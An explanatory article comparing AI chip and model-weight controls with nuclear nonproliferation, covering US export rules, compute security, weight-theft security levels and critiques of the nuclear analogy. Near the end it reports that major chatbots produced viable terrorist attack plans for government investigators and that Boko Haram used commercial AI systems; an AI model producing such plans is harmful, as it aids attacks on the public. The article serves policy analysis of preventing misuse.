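# Treating AI chips and model weights like fissile material: nonproliferation proposals aimed at rogue states and terrorists

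## What are AI chips, model weights and nuclear nonproliferation?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the set of treaties, inspections and trade rules governments use to limit who can acquire nuclear weapons. Several AI policy proposals borrow from it. They would keep advanced AI from hostile states and terrorist groups by controlling AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. In both fields, nonproliferation policy limits who can get a dangerous capability, rather than deterring its use or reducing the harm it does. It works by denial, which means keeping that capability, or an input to it, out of a given actor's hands.

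### Chips, training and weights

A large AI model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers in it. Nearly all the work is multiplying numbers and adding the results, and most of the multiplications can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor does relatively few at once, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has thousands of small arithmetic units with very fast memory beside them. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the amount of calculation and the hardware that supplies it.

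Training sets the model's numbers. The model guesses the next word in a passage of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, on more than 16,000 H100 chips working together for weeks. Leading developers have since used much larger clusters.

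Running a model, called inference, doesn't change its weights. The chips run the user's question through the model once for each word fragment in the answer, which takes far less hardware than training. If each weight takes up one byte, Llama 3.1 405B is 405 gigabytes and fits in the 640 gigabytes of fast memory on a single server with eight H100s. Serving millions of people at once takes many such servers, so running a popular model can use as much compute as training it did.

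Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it with a little more training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model can apply model safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and identity checks meant to prevent misuse. It can also cut off a customer. Someone with a copy of the weights can leave out the filters and train the refusals away. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Llama.

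Model weights are a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a 10-gigabit connection in about eleven minutes. Nobody can recall the copy afterwards. Chips are physical objects that have to be made in a factory, and an owner who gives some away has fewer left. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply.

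Customers can also use AI chips without possessing them, through remote access. They rent the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre, often in another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the customer receives no hardware, software or technology in the process.

### How nuclear nonproliferation works

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent up. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical plant has to separate it out. A basic problem for the nonproliferation regime is that centrifuges that make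 reactor fuel can also make bomb material.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a device before 1967. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" under Article IV to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to the technology. About 190 states belong. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

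Inspection is the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and its system of nuclear safeguards starts from bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material and reports what enters and leaves each plant. Inspectors then check the books against the material itself: they count, weigh and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind between visits. At the end of each period the operator closes the balance:

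$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", *PB* is the measured stock at the start, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out and *PE* is the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and then measures 108. Its MUF is 2 kilograms.

A gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material may come from theft or imprecise scales, so inspectors compare it with the expected measurement error. They also compare it with a "significant quantity", the amount from which the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes someone could make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This works well in most places because inspectors can count the fuel rods. It is harder where material flows through pipes as liquid or powder. A plant that separates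 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there also rely heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

Accounting also covers only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member under inspection, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state provides broader information and lets inspectors visit places it has not declared as holding nuclear material and take environmental samples there.

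Another body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, sets guidelines for trade in nuclear equipment. It grew out of meetings that the main exporting countries began in 1975, after India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Its 48 member governments agree the guidelines by consensus, with no binding treaty, and each applies them through its own export licences. Buyers of reactors, enrichment equipment and other items made for nuclear use must accept nuclear safeguards. A separate list covers dual-use goods such as certain machine tools. China, Russia and Belarus are members, but the United States omits them from its own list of Suppliers Group countries. That list is in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on chips.

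While the rules above address governments, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 addresses terrorists and smugglers. The Council adopted it in April 2004, a few months after the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea was exposed. The resolution binds all UN members, including those that have not signed the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must not help non-state actors, defined as people or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", to acquire such weapons. They must also make it a crime for non-state actors to try, account for and guard the relevant materials, and control their export. There are no inspectors, but a Council committee collects reports from governments on what they have done.

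### The American export rules

No international body does for AI chips what the IAEA does for uranium. The nearest equivalent in force is US export control law, which requires sellers to get a government licence for certain exports. The rules give each kind of controlled good a classification number, which for AI chips is 3A090. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a licence unless the applicant can show good reason to grant it, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

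Which destinations need a licence depends on lettered country groups, and the one that matters most is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Its membership follows the State Department's embargo list, which prevails wherever the two differ. In early December 2026 it has 22 members:

- Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Eritrea
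- Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia
- Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number. Cambodia was the twenty-third member until the State Department lifted its embargo in November 2025 and BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed the country from the group in February 2026. Some lawyers' summaries, such as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), still included it that November. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules add it by name.

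The licence requirement for chips covers more than these 22 countries. It also applies to groups D:1 (national security) and D:4 (missile technology) and, since November 2026, to five more countries that the US government considers likely routes for diversion, which means moving a legally exported chip on to a buyer who is not allowed to have it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists them as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Under guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May, sellers also need a licence for chips going to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in D:5 or Macau. This includes a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Ireland.

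Governments can also restrict trade with particular companies and people. The US Entity List names foreign parties that officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy, and anyone supplying them with controlled goods needs a licence. Listed firms have sometimes traded through affiliates with other names. A September 2025 rule would have extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended it through January 10, 2027 (Kelley Drye, *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). Terrorist groups are not covered by lists of countries, so the Treasury Department keeps separate lists of designated terrorists and foreign terrorist organisations and runs embargoes against them.

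Controlling these chips is difficult because a factory in Taiwan makes most of them. US law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export rules to a product made abroad if certain American technology or software went into designing it, or into the equipment that made it. Since practically every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, the rule covers nearly all leading AI chips, wherever they are sold. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the same approach to chipmaking machinery.

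Model weights currently have no such control. BIS created one in January 2025 as part of the AI diffusion rule, covering the most advanced models whose developers had not published the weights. BIS never enforced the rule, and it removed the control when it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

To decide which chips count as advanced, the regulations use a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

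$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 495 MacTOPS, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The score is the same for 8-bit numbers because the chip performs twice as many steps per second.

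The bureau set the present thresholds in October 2023, replacing an earlier set of criteria with two simpler ones in Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the stricter category, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also fall in that category if its TPP is high for its size, since a buyer could otherwise make up for weaker chips by wiring together more of them. The bureau also uses TPP to measure whole data centres. The remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B had about 250 million TPP.

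### "Rogue states"

American officials made the phrase "rogue state" common in the 1990s, but neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the US export rules define it. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, wrote in 1994 of "backlash states" and named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. In 2000 the State Department switched to "states of concern", and the Bush administration soon switched back. Iraq dropped off the usual list after the American invasion of 2003, and Libya after it gave up its weapons programmes at the end of that year. Today the phrase mostly refers to Iran and North Korea, and sometimes also to Syria or Cuba.

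"Rogue state" is a political label that expresses one government's judgement of another's conduct, and its use changes with relations between them. Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but are seldom called rogue states. China, which has by far the most advanced AI industry of any country in US export-control group D:5, is also seldom called one. Some AI proposals instead refer to "rogue actors", a phrase that covers both small pariah states and terrorist groups.

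## What do the nonproliferation proposals for AI ask for?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for handling AI the way governments handle fissile material. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang was head of Scale AI, which prepares training data, when the paper came out in March 2025. Their strategy combines deterrence between great powers, investment in domestic chipmaking and military AI, and nonproliferation measures aimed at "rogue actors".

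### Why deterrence isn't enough

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that one great power will try to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to dominate the others. They expect rivals to stop such an attempt by sabotage. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide and fairly easy to damage. A rival could corrupt the training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the building. A government that expects sabotage has a reason not to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

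Threats of this kind don't work on a terrorist group. The group has no giant data centre to sabotage, since it would use a model that someone else had trained. It often has no cities to lose, and its members may be willing to die. Deterrence works by changing an opponent's intentions, and when nobody can count on doing that, the remaining option is to limit what the opponent can do. Hendrycks and colleagues think even one failure could be catastrophic, because the harms they have in mind are engineered pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

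The argument that rogue actors can't be deterred is weaker for small pariah states than for terrorists. North Korea's government wants to survive, so the prospect of retaliation gives it a strong reason not to use its nuclear weapons. A better reason to keep dangerous AI from such a state is that every new holder might sell it, lose it to thieves or have an accident with it. A. Q. Khan's network, for example, sold nuclear technology to other states. Some terrorist groups may also be deterrable, because they hold territory or depend on a state sponsor that others can threaten. The argument is strongest for a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive the attack.

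### Compute security

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is and to stop smugglers from getting chips to rogue actors. They call this compute security. Governments would license each sale and record which chips went to which buyer. To stay current, the record would also have to cover resales and moves, so inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against it. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete chips, so that they couldn't easily explain a missing chip by saying they had thrown it away. Governments would also warn their allies about suspicious shipments.

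The last element is a change to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, so that the chip can help establish which country it is in. This is one form of location verification.

Most of these measures resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency's accounting for nuclear material, except that they track chips by serial number instead of material by the kilogram. They would go further than the American export rules of December 2026, which require a licence only for certain destinations and customers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) submitted a shorter version when the Trump administration asked for ideas for the AI Action Plan, its 2025 policy programme. CAIS asked for robust export controls, mandatory location verification for advanced chips and stronger enforcement.

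The case for focusing on chips depends on compute being roughly as important to AI as fissile material is to a bomb. To support this, Hendrycks and colleagues put the correlation between compute and scores on benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, above 95 per cent, citing two papers.

In one of them, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected test results for 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. They condensed each model's results into a score for general capability, *S*, and compared it with the compute used in training, *C*. Within a family, the models fall close to a straight line:

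$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

The line accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in scores, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 95 per cent. The subscript *f* means that each family has its own line, so two developers who use the same amount of compute can build models of quite different ability if one has better data or methods. Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Denying a developer nine tenths of the compute would therefore put it one such step behind, rather than remove nine tenths of its capability.

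The other paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, examines whether tests of AI safety mostly measure how capable a model is. For 21 chat models with known or estimated training compute, the rank correlation between compute and score was 79.8 per cent on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and 61.5 per cent on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Both correlations are strong across different developers, but well below 95 per cent.

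The scoring method also changes the result. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), the correlation with training compute weakens as scoring moves from the probability a model gives to the correct answer towards the share of questions it gets right, which is what most people mean by a benchmark score.

Compute is a good predictor of how capable a new model will be, especially when a developer scales up a method it already has. That supports chip controls against a government that wants to train its own leading model. It is little evidence for using them against terrorists, because the correlation is between a model's scores and the compute used to train it, and a terrorist group doesn't need to train anything. The single eight-chip server that can run Llama 3.1 405B has a total processing performance of about 127,000,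 roughly a hundredth of the threshold in the American remote-access rule.

A group may not need its own server. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They told her that the group had used major commercial AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve its security. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, but these fighters got help from advanced AI without buying any AI chips, because the systems ran on chips that belonged to the companies.

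Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that chips limit the scale of an attack. One server is enough to ask a model about a pathogen, but thousands of copies of an AI hacker attacking a country's power companies at once would need far more hardware. They make a similar point about national economies, where they expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has to run AI systems as well as on how good the systems are. This answer is plausible, and it gives compute security some value against non-state actors. Bioterrorism, where a few good answers might be enough, would still be left mostly to the other two parts of the plan.

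### Information security

Chip controls do little about a capable model that already exists. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want developers to protect the weights of the most advanced models from thieves and their own staff. An employee might sell the weights, be blackmailed into handing them over, or publish them in what the paper calls an "ideological leak", believing that AI should be open to everyone. Strict security slows researchers down, and the paper lists this tradeoff among the hard problems that no technical fix will settle.

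How much security is enough depends on the attacker. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, list 38 ways to steal weights and estimate which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. From this they derive five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a typical attacker that the defences should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
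|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

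Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that companies could keep their weights from a determined superpower, which in RAND's terms means giving up on SL5. They do want to stop terrorists, insiders and pariah states. SL3 roughly fits the first two but is a poor fit for pariah states. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and a state that can do that is a stronger attacker than SL3 is designed to stop.

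*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's security scale (SL3), which would leave them open to theft by nation-states. This is one outside judgement, and companies publish little that would let anyone check it. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels 2 to 4 for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that the framework doesn't specify the measures behind those levels. DeepMind explained that it expects the measures to change substantially. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026), which covers the highest level, is only a first version of the requirements.

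Incidents suggest that even SL3 is hard to maintain. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release, through access the company had given a contractor. Access to a model is much less serious than possession of its weights, because the company can end the access. Still, a contractor's account is the kind of weak point a criminal would look for.

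Training methods are also worth stealing. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* finds this kind of loss harder to prevent than the theft of weights, because a training method is spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and someone can pass it on in a short conversation. Better methods let a developer get more capability from the same compute, so these leaks also weaken chip controls.

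RAND's security levels describe what a company would need to do. Another RAND report sets out four arrangements for making sure that it does: standards that a government enforces on high-risk developers, security approval as a condition of selling AI to the federal government, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with more help and intelligence from the government. Only the first would bind a developer that has no interest in government contracts or industry approval.

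### Expert-level virology models

The most drastic proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues is an international ban on publicly releasing the weights of AI models with expert-level skill in virology. Such a model could guide someone with little training through laboratory problems that now take years of experience to solve. Nobody can recall published weights, so a release in one country would help terrorists everywhere, and a national ban would not be enough.

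The ban would depend on what a model can do, so it would not apply to most open-weight models. Someone would have to test each model before release and decide what counts as an expert. The rule would also need to cover every country with developers near that level, including China. The paper predicts that China would cooperate because terrorists threaten it too.

The authors think releasing dangerous weights to the public may be worse than losing them to a rival power. Threats can still deter a rival government from using a stolen model to cause a pandemic, but they can't deter people who download the model anonymously. However, a rival that stole the weights could also leak or publish them.

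The ban would take a legitimate tool away from some people. Vaccine researchers, universities and firms in poorer countries can study and adapt an open-weight model without a company's permission. If the best virology models stayed closed, those researchers would depend on a few mostly American companies for access.

### AI security

Hendrycks and colleagues use "AI security" to mean measures that stop customers from misusing a model while its developer still controls it. Their precedent is the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Many of these companies check each request against the sequences of dangerous pathogens before filling it.

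An AI company would train its model to refuse harmful requests and would filter users' questions and the model's answers. Customer checks would let it offer sensitive functions to people with a good reason to use them, such as virologists at a known institute, but not to anonymous accounts. Government testing makes sense because some weapons knowledge is secret, so a company can't fully test for it alone. Liability, the duty to pay for harm caused by carelessness, would give companies a financial reason to take these measures seriously.

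Of the three levers, this one most directly affects a group like Boko Haram, which used the companies' own services, but it isn't working reliably yet. Juelich recounts that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The finding shows that the model safeguards failed, but not how much the plans would add to what a determined group could work out without AI.

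Model safeguards stop working once someone else has the weights, so AI security depends on information security. If both fail, compute security gives some protection, but little against a group that needs only one server.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation delays rogue actors' access to dangerous AI, but they don't claim that the three levers together would prevent it forever. Computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, so many others will later be able to develop capabilities that only a few companies have now. How much the delay is worth depends on what governments do with it, for example whether they improve their defences against pandemics.

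### Other proposals that use the nuclear model

Several people with more direct power over AI have made the same comparison. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, lists some of them. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman often brings up the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. CIA director John Ratcliffe has also used the nuclear analogy.

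These comparisons lead to different policies. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA, of the kind Altman suggested, would spend much of its time checking leading developers, including OpenAI, and would do little to stop a terrorist group from downloading a model. The three levers in *Superintelligence Strategy* are closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Security Council Resolution 1540, which try to keep materials away from people who don't have them. Strict chip controls would do nothing about a dangerous project inside an American company.

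In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that cut off foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive was far broader than any measure aimed at rogue actors, since it applied to Canadian doctors as well as Iranian officials. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, was sceptical because export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

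## Are AI chips and model weights like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues say the aim of compute security is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) compares the production of enriched uranium and AI models stage by stage. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills refine it, and an enrichment plant turns it into reactor fuel or bomb material. Factories turn silicon into chips, and a data centre uses the chips to turn data into a model. The data centre matches the enrichment plant, and the model weights match the enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues note that this makes a chip more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing and doesn't end up in the product.

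*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their writers mostly agree that both technologies have civil and military uses and could do enormous harm, but that AI differs in being software, led by private companies and hard to verify. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

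### Scarcity

Denial only works on an input that people can't easily get elsewhere. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear weapons depend on such an input and AI doesn't. Whoever controls the special materials in a bomb can physically stop a country from building one, but AI is mostly software, and developers increasingly design it for mass use. They accept that training can take supercomputers and heavy investment, but they think open models make AI very hard or impossible to contain.

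Kahn and Horowitz (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give the chip argument more credit. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. They say chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material, and that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate the supply. But they expect that dominance to be temporary, because export controls give Chinese firms a strong reason to develop substitutes. Smugglers already get some chips past the controls. Chips slightly behind the best are still very useful, and better algorithms get more performance from each chip.

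The proponents' best answer is that leading chips have a narrower supply chain than nuclear technology. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, while some steps in making a leading chip have only one. Uranium ore is about as common as tin, and more than a dozen countries have mined it, although Kahn and Horowitz write that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. The hard part is enriching uranium, and Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all managed that with help from centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. None of them could build one of ASML's best lithography machines.

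Their point about time is stronger, at least for China. In an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the uranium comparison. Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and said that China can make its own chips. Patel cited estimates that China, without the most advanced lithography, can produce about a tenth of the computing power that the United States has. Huang replied that China has plenty of spare electricity and can link more of its weaker chips together. Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling to China, agreed that Chinese firms prefer Nvidia's chips because they are better, but he and Patel disagreed about how far using more chips can make up for their lower quality.

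The comparison still holds for China, which has its own chip industry, because suppliers also lose control over a state that has its own centrifuges. China is roughly where Pakistan was in the 1980s. Iran, North Korea and every terrorist group still depend on chips made by others because they can't make leading chips themselves.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue that the one important similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is that both need finite physical inputs. They also note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. That means many more organisations to watch than a few state weapons programmes, although most of those companies buy their chips from the same suppliers.

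### Counting

Nuclear materials leave measurable traces. Afina and Lewis say this is a main reason inspections work, since a routine visit can pick up tiny amounts and expose secret work. Chips leave no such traces. Sastry and colleagues concede that this makes chips harder to detect at ports, and that inspectors couldn't reuse methods that identify a material's composition from its radiation. The difference in detectability between chips and nuclear materials is smaller at a border than in a plant, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and some lead shielding hides it.

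Counting chips in a known building is easier than measuring nuclear material. A plant that separates plutonium can have a measurement error of several bombs' worth, while chips can be counted exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors check each chip's unique identifier and compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw, which could reveal undeclared ones. Cameras and seals would also work in a server hall. Nuclear inspectors rely on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with notes.

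The problem is chips outside the known buildings, and whether they can be found depends mostly on the size of the installation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. That is plausible for a site with 100,000 H100s, which needs its own substation and cooling plant, but less so for two eight-chip servers, which draw about 20 kilowatts at full load and fit in a storeroom.

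### How much is enough?

Kahn and Horowitz argue that nuclear weapons have a binary value, since even a crude one changes a state's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They say superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the concept unproven.

A bomb needs a minimum mass of fissile material, because below that mass a chain reaction dies out. A smuggler who needs 25 kilograms and gets 20 may have nothing usable, while a developer who wants 10,000 chips and gets 8,000 can train for ten weeks instead of eight. Hendrycks and colleagues compare how compute determines a model's ability to how the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield, but the comparison holds only above the minimum mass.

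Patel argued that the lack of a threshold supports export controls, because any extra compute helps a rival, so withholding each shipment does some good. This is a fair reply, and it means that chip controls can be useful even if some chips get through. But without a threshold, officials have no natural place to draw a line. The 12 million TPP figure in the American remote-access rule is an administrative choice that doesn't correspond to any physical change.

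A threshold also helps governments notice when someone has crossed it. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. According to an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, no such filter would detect the arrival of superintelligence.

### One bomb and one model

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At 90 per cent enrichment, that is about 28 kilograms of metal, which would fill a 1.5-litre bottle. The figure is a planning number, since a skilled designer can build a weapon with less.

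Producing it is a much bigger job. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which account for both how much uranium a plant processes and how far it raises the concentration of uranium-235. Making one significant quantity takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 units of work, if the waste retains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Iran's first-generation centrifuge does a little under one unit a year, so a plant would need about 6,000 of them to do this in a year.

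For a model, the main constraint on running it is memory. The chips have to hold all the weights, so the minimum number of chips is

$$N = \frac{P \times b}{M}$$

where *P* is the number of weights, *b* is the bytes used for each one and *M* is the memory on each chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and 1,000 divided by 80 is 12.5, so it needs 13 chips. Users also need some memory for the text the model is working on, and servers usually come with eight chips, so two servers with 16 chips are a realistic minimum. At half a byte per weight, which costs some accuracy, the model shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits on one server. The guide site Local AI Master gives that minimum of eight H100s for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights.

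Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a current example. It has about a trillion weights in 128 specialised parts, but uses only about 52 billion of them in any one step, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). This makes the model faster to run but doesn't reduce the memory it needs by much, because the next step may use different parts. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight chips.

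Training it took far more. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral used 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for about two months. The clearest comparison between training and running a model is for the company's previous model, Mistral Large 3, because both figures are for the same type of chip. Mistral trained its 675 billion weights on 3,000 H200s, according to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era*. Nvidia's technical page for the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists one server with eight H200s as enough to run it, so training took 375 times as many chips.

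| Task | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Make uranium for one bomb | About 6,000 early Iranian centrifuges for a year |
| Use uranium for one bomb | 25 kg of uranium-235, which the bomb uses up |
| Train Mistral Large 4 | 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips for about two months |
| Train at the frontier | 100,000 H100s or more |
| Run a trillion-weight model | 13 H100s at one byte per weight, reusable |

The frontier figure is the size of the first Colossus cluster, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024. It has about 7,700 times as many chips as the 13 in the last row.

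Training a model looks a lot like enriching uranium. Each takes thousands of specialised machines running for months in a large building, and an outsider has a good chance of noticing. Running a model has no good nuclear counterpart. Thirteen H100s can be enough to run one, and they make up about 0.01 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster. Chips in big clusters break down regularly, so a dozen missing chips could be mistaken for failed ones. An inspector who wanted to rule that out would have to account for nearly every chip. Anyone with access to the 13 chips could also use them to run the model again the next day.

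The calculation gives the minimum number of chips for one copy of a model, which rises with the model's size. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Nvidia. At one byte per weight, it would need 35 H100s, which fit in five servers.

### Civil and weapons uses

Klyman and Piliero think the clearest difference is that peaceful uses of nuclear technology can be separated from military ones. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or separating plutonium itself, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements on such terms with nearly 50 countries. Peaceful and harmful uses of AI can't be separated this way, because a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

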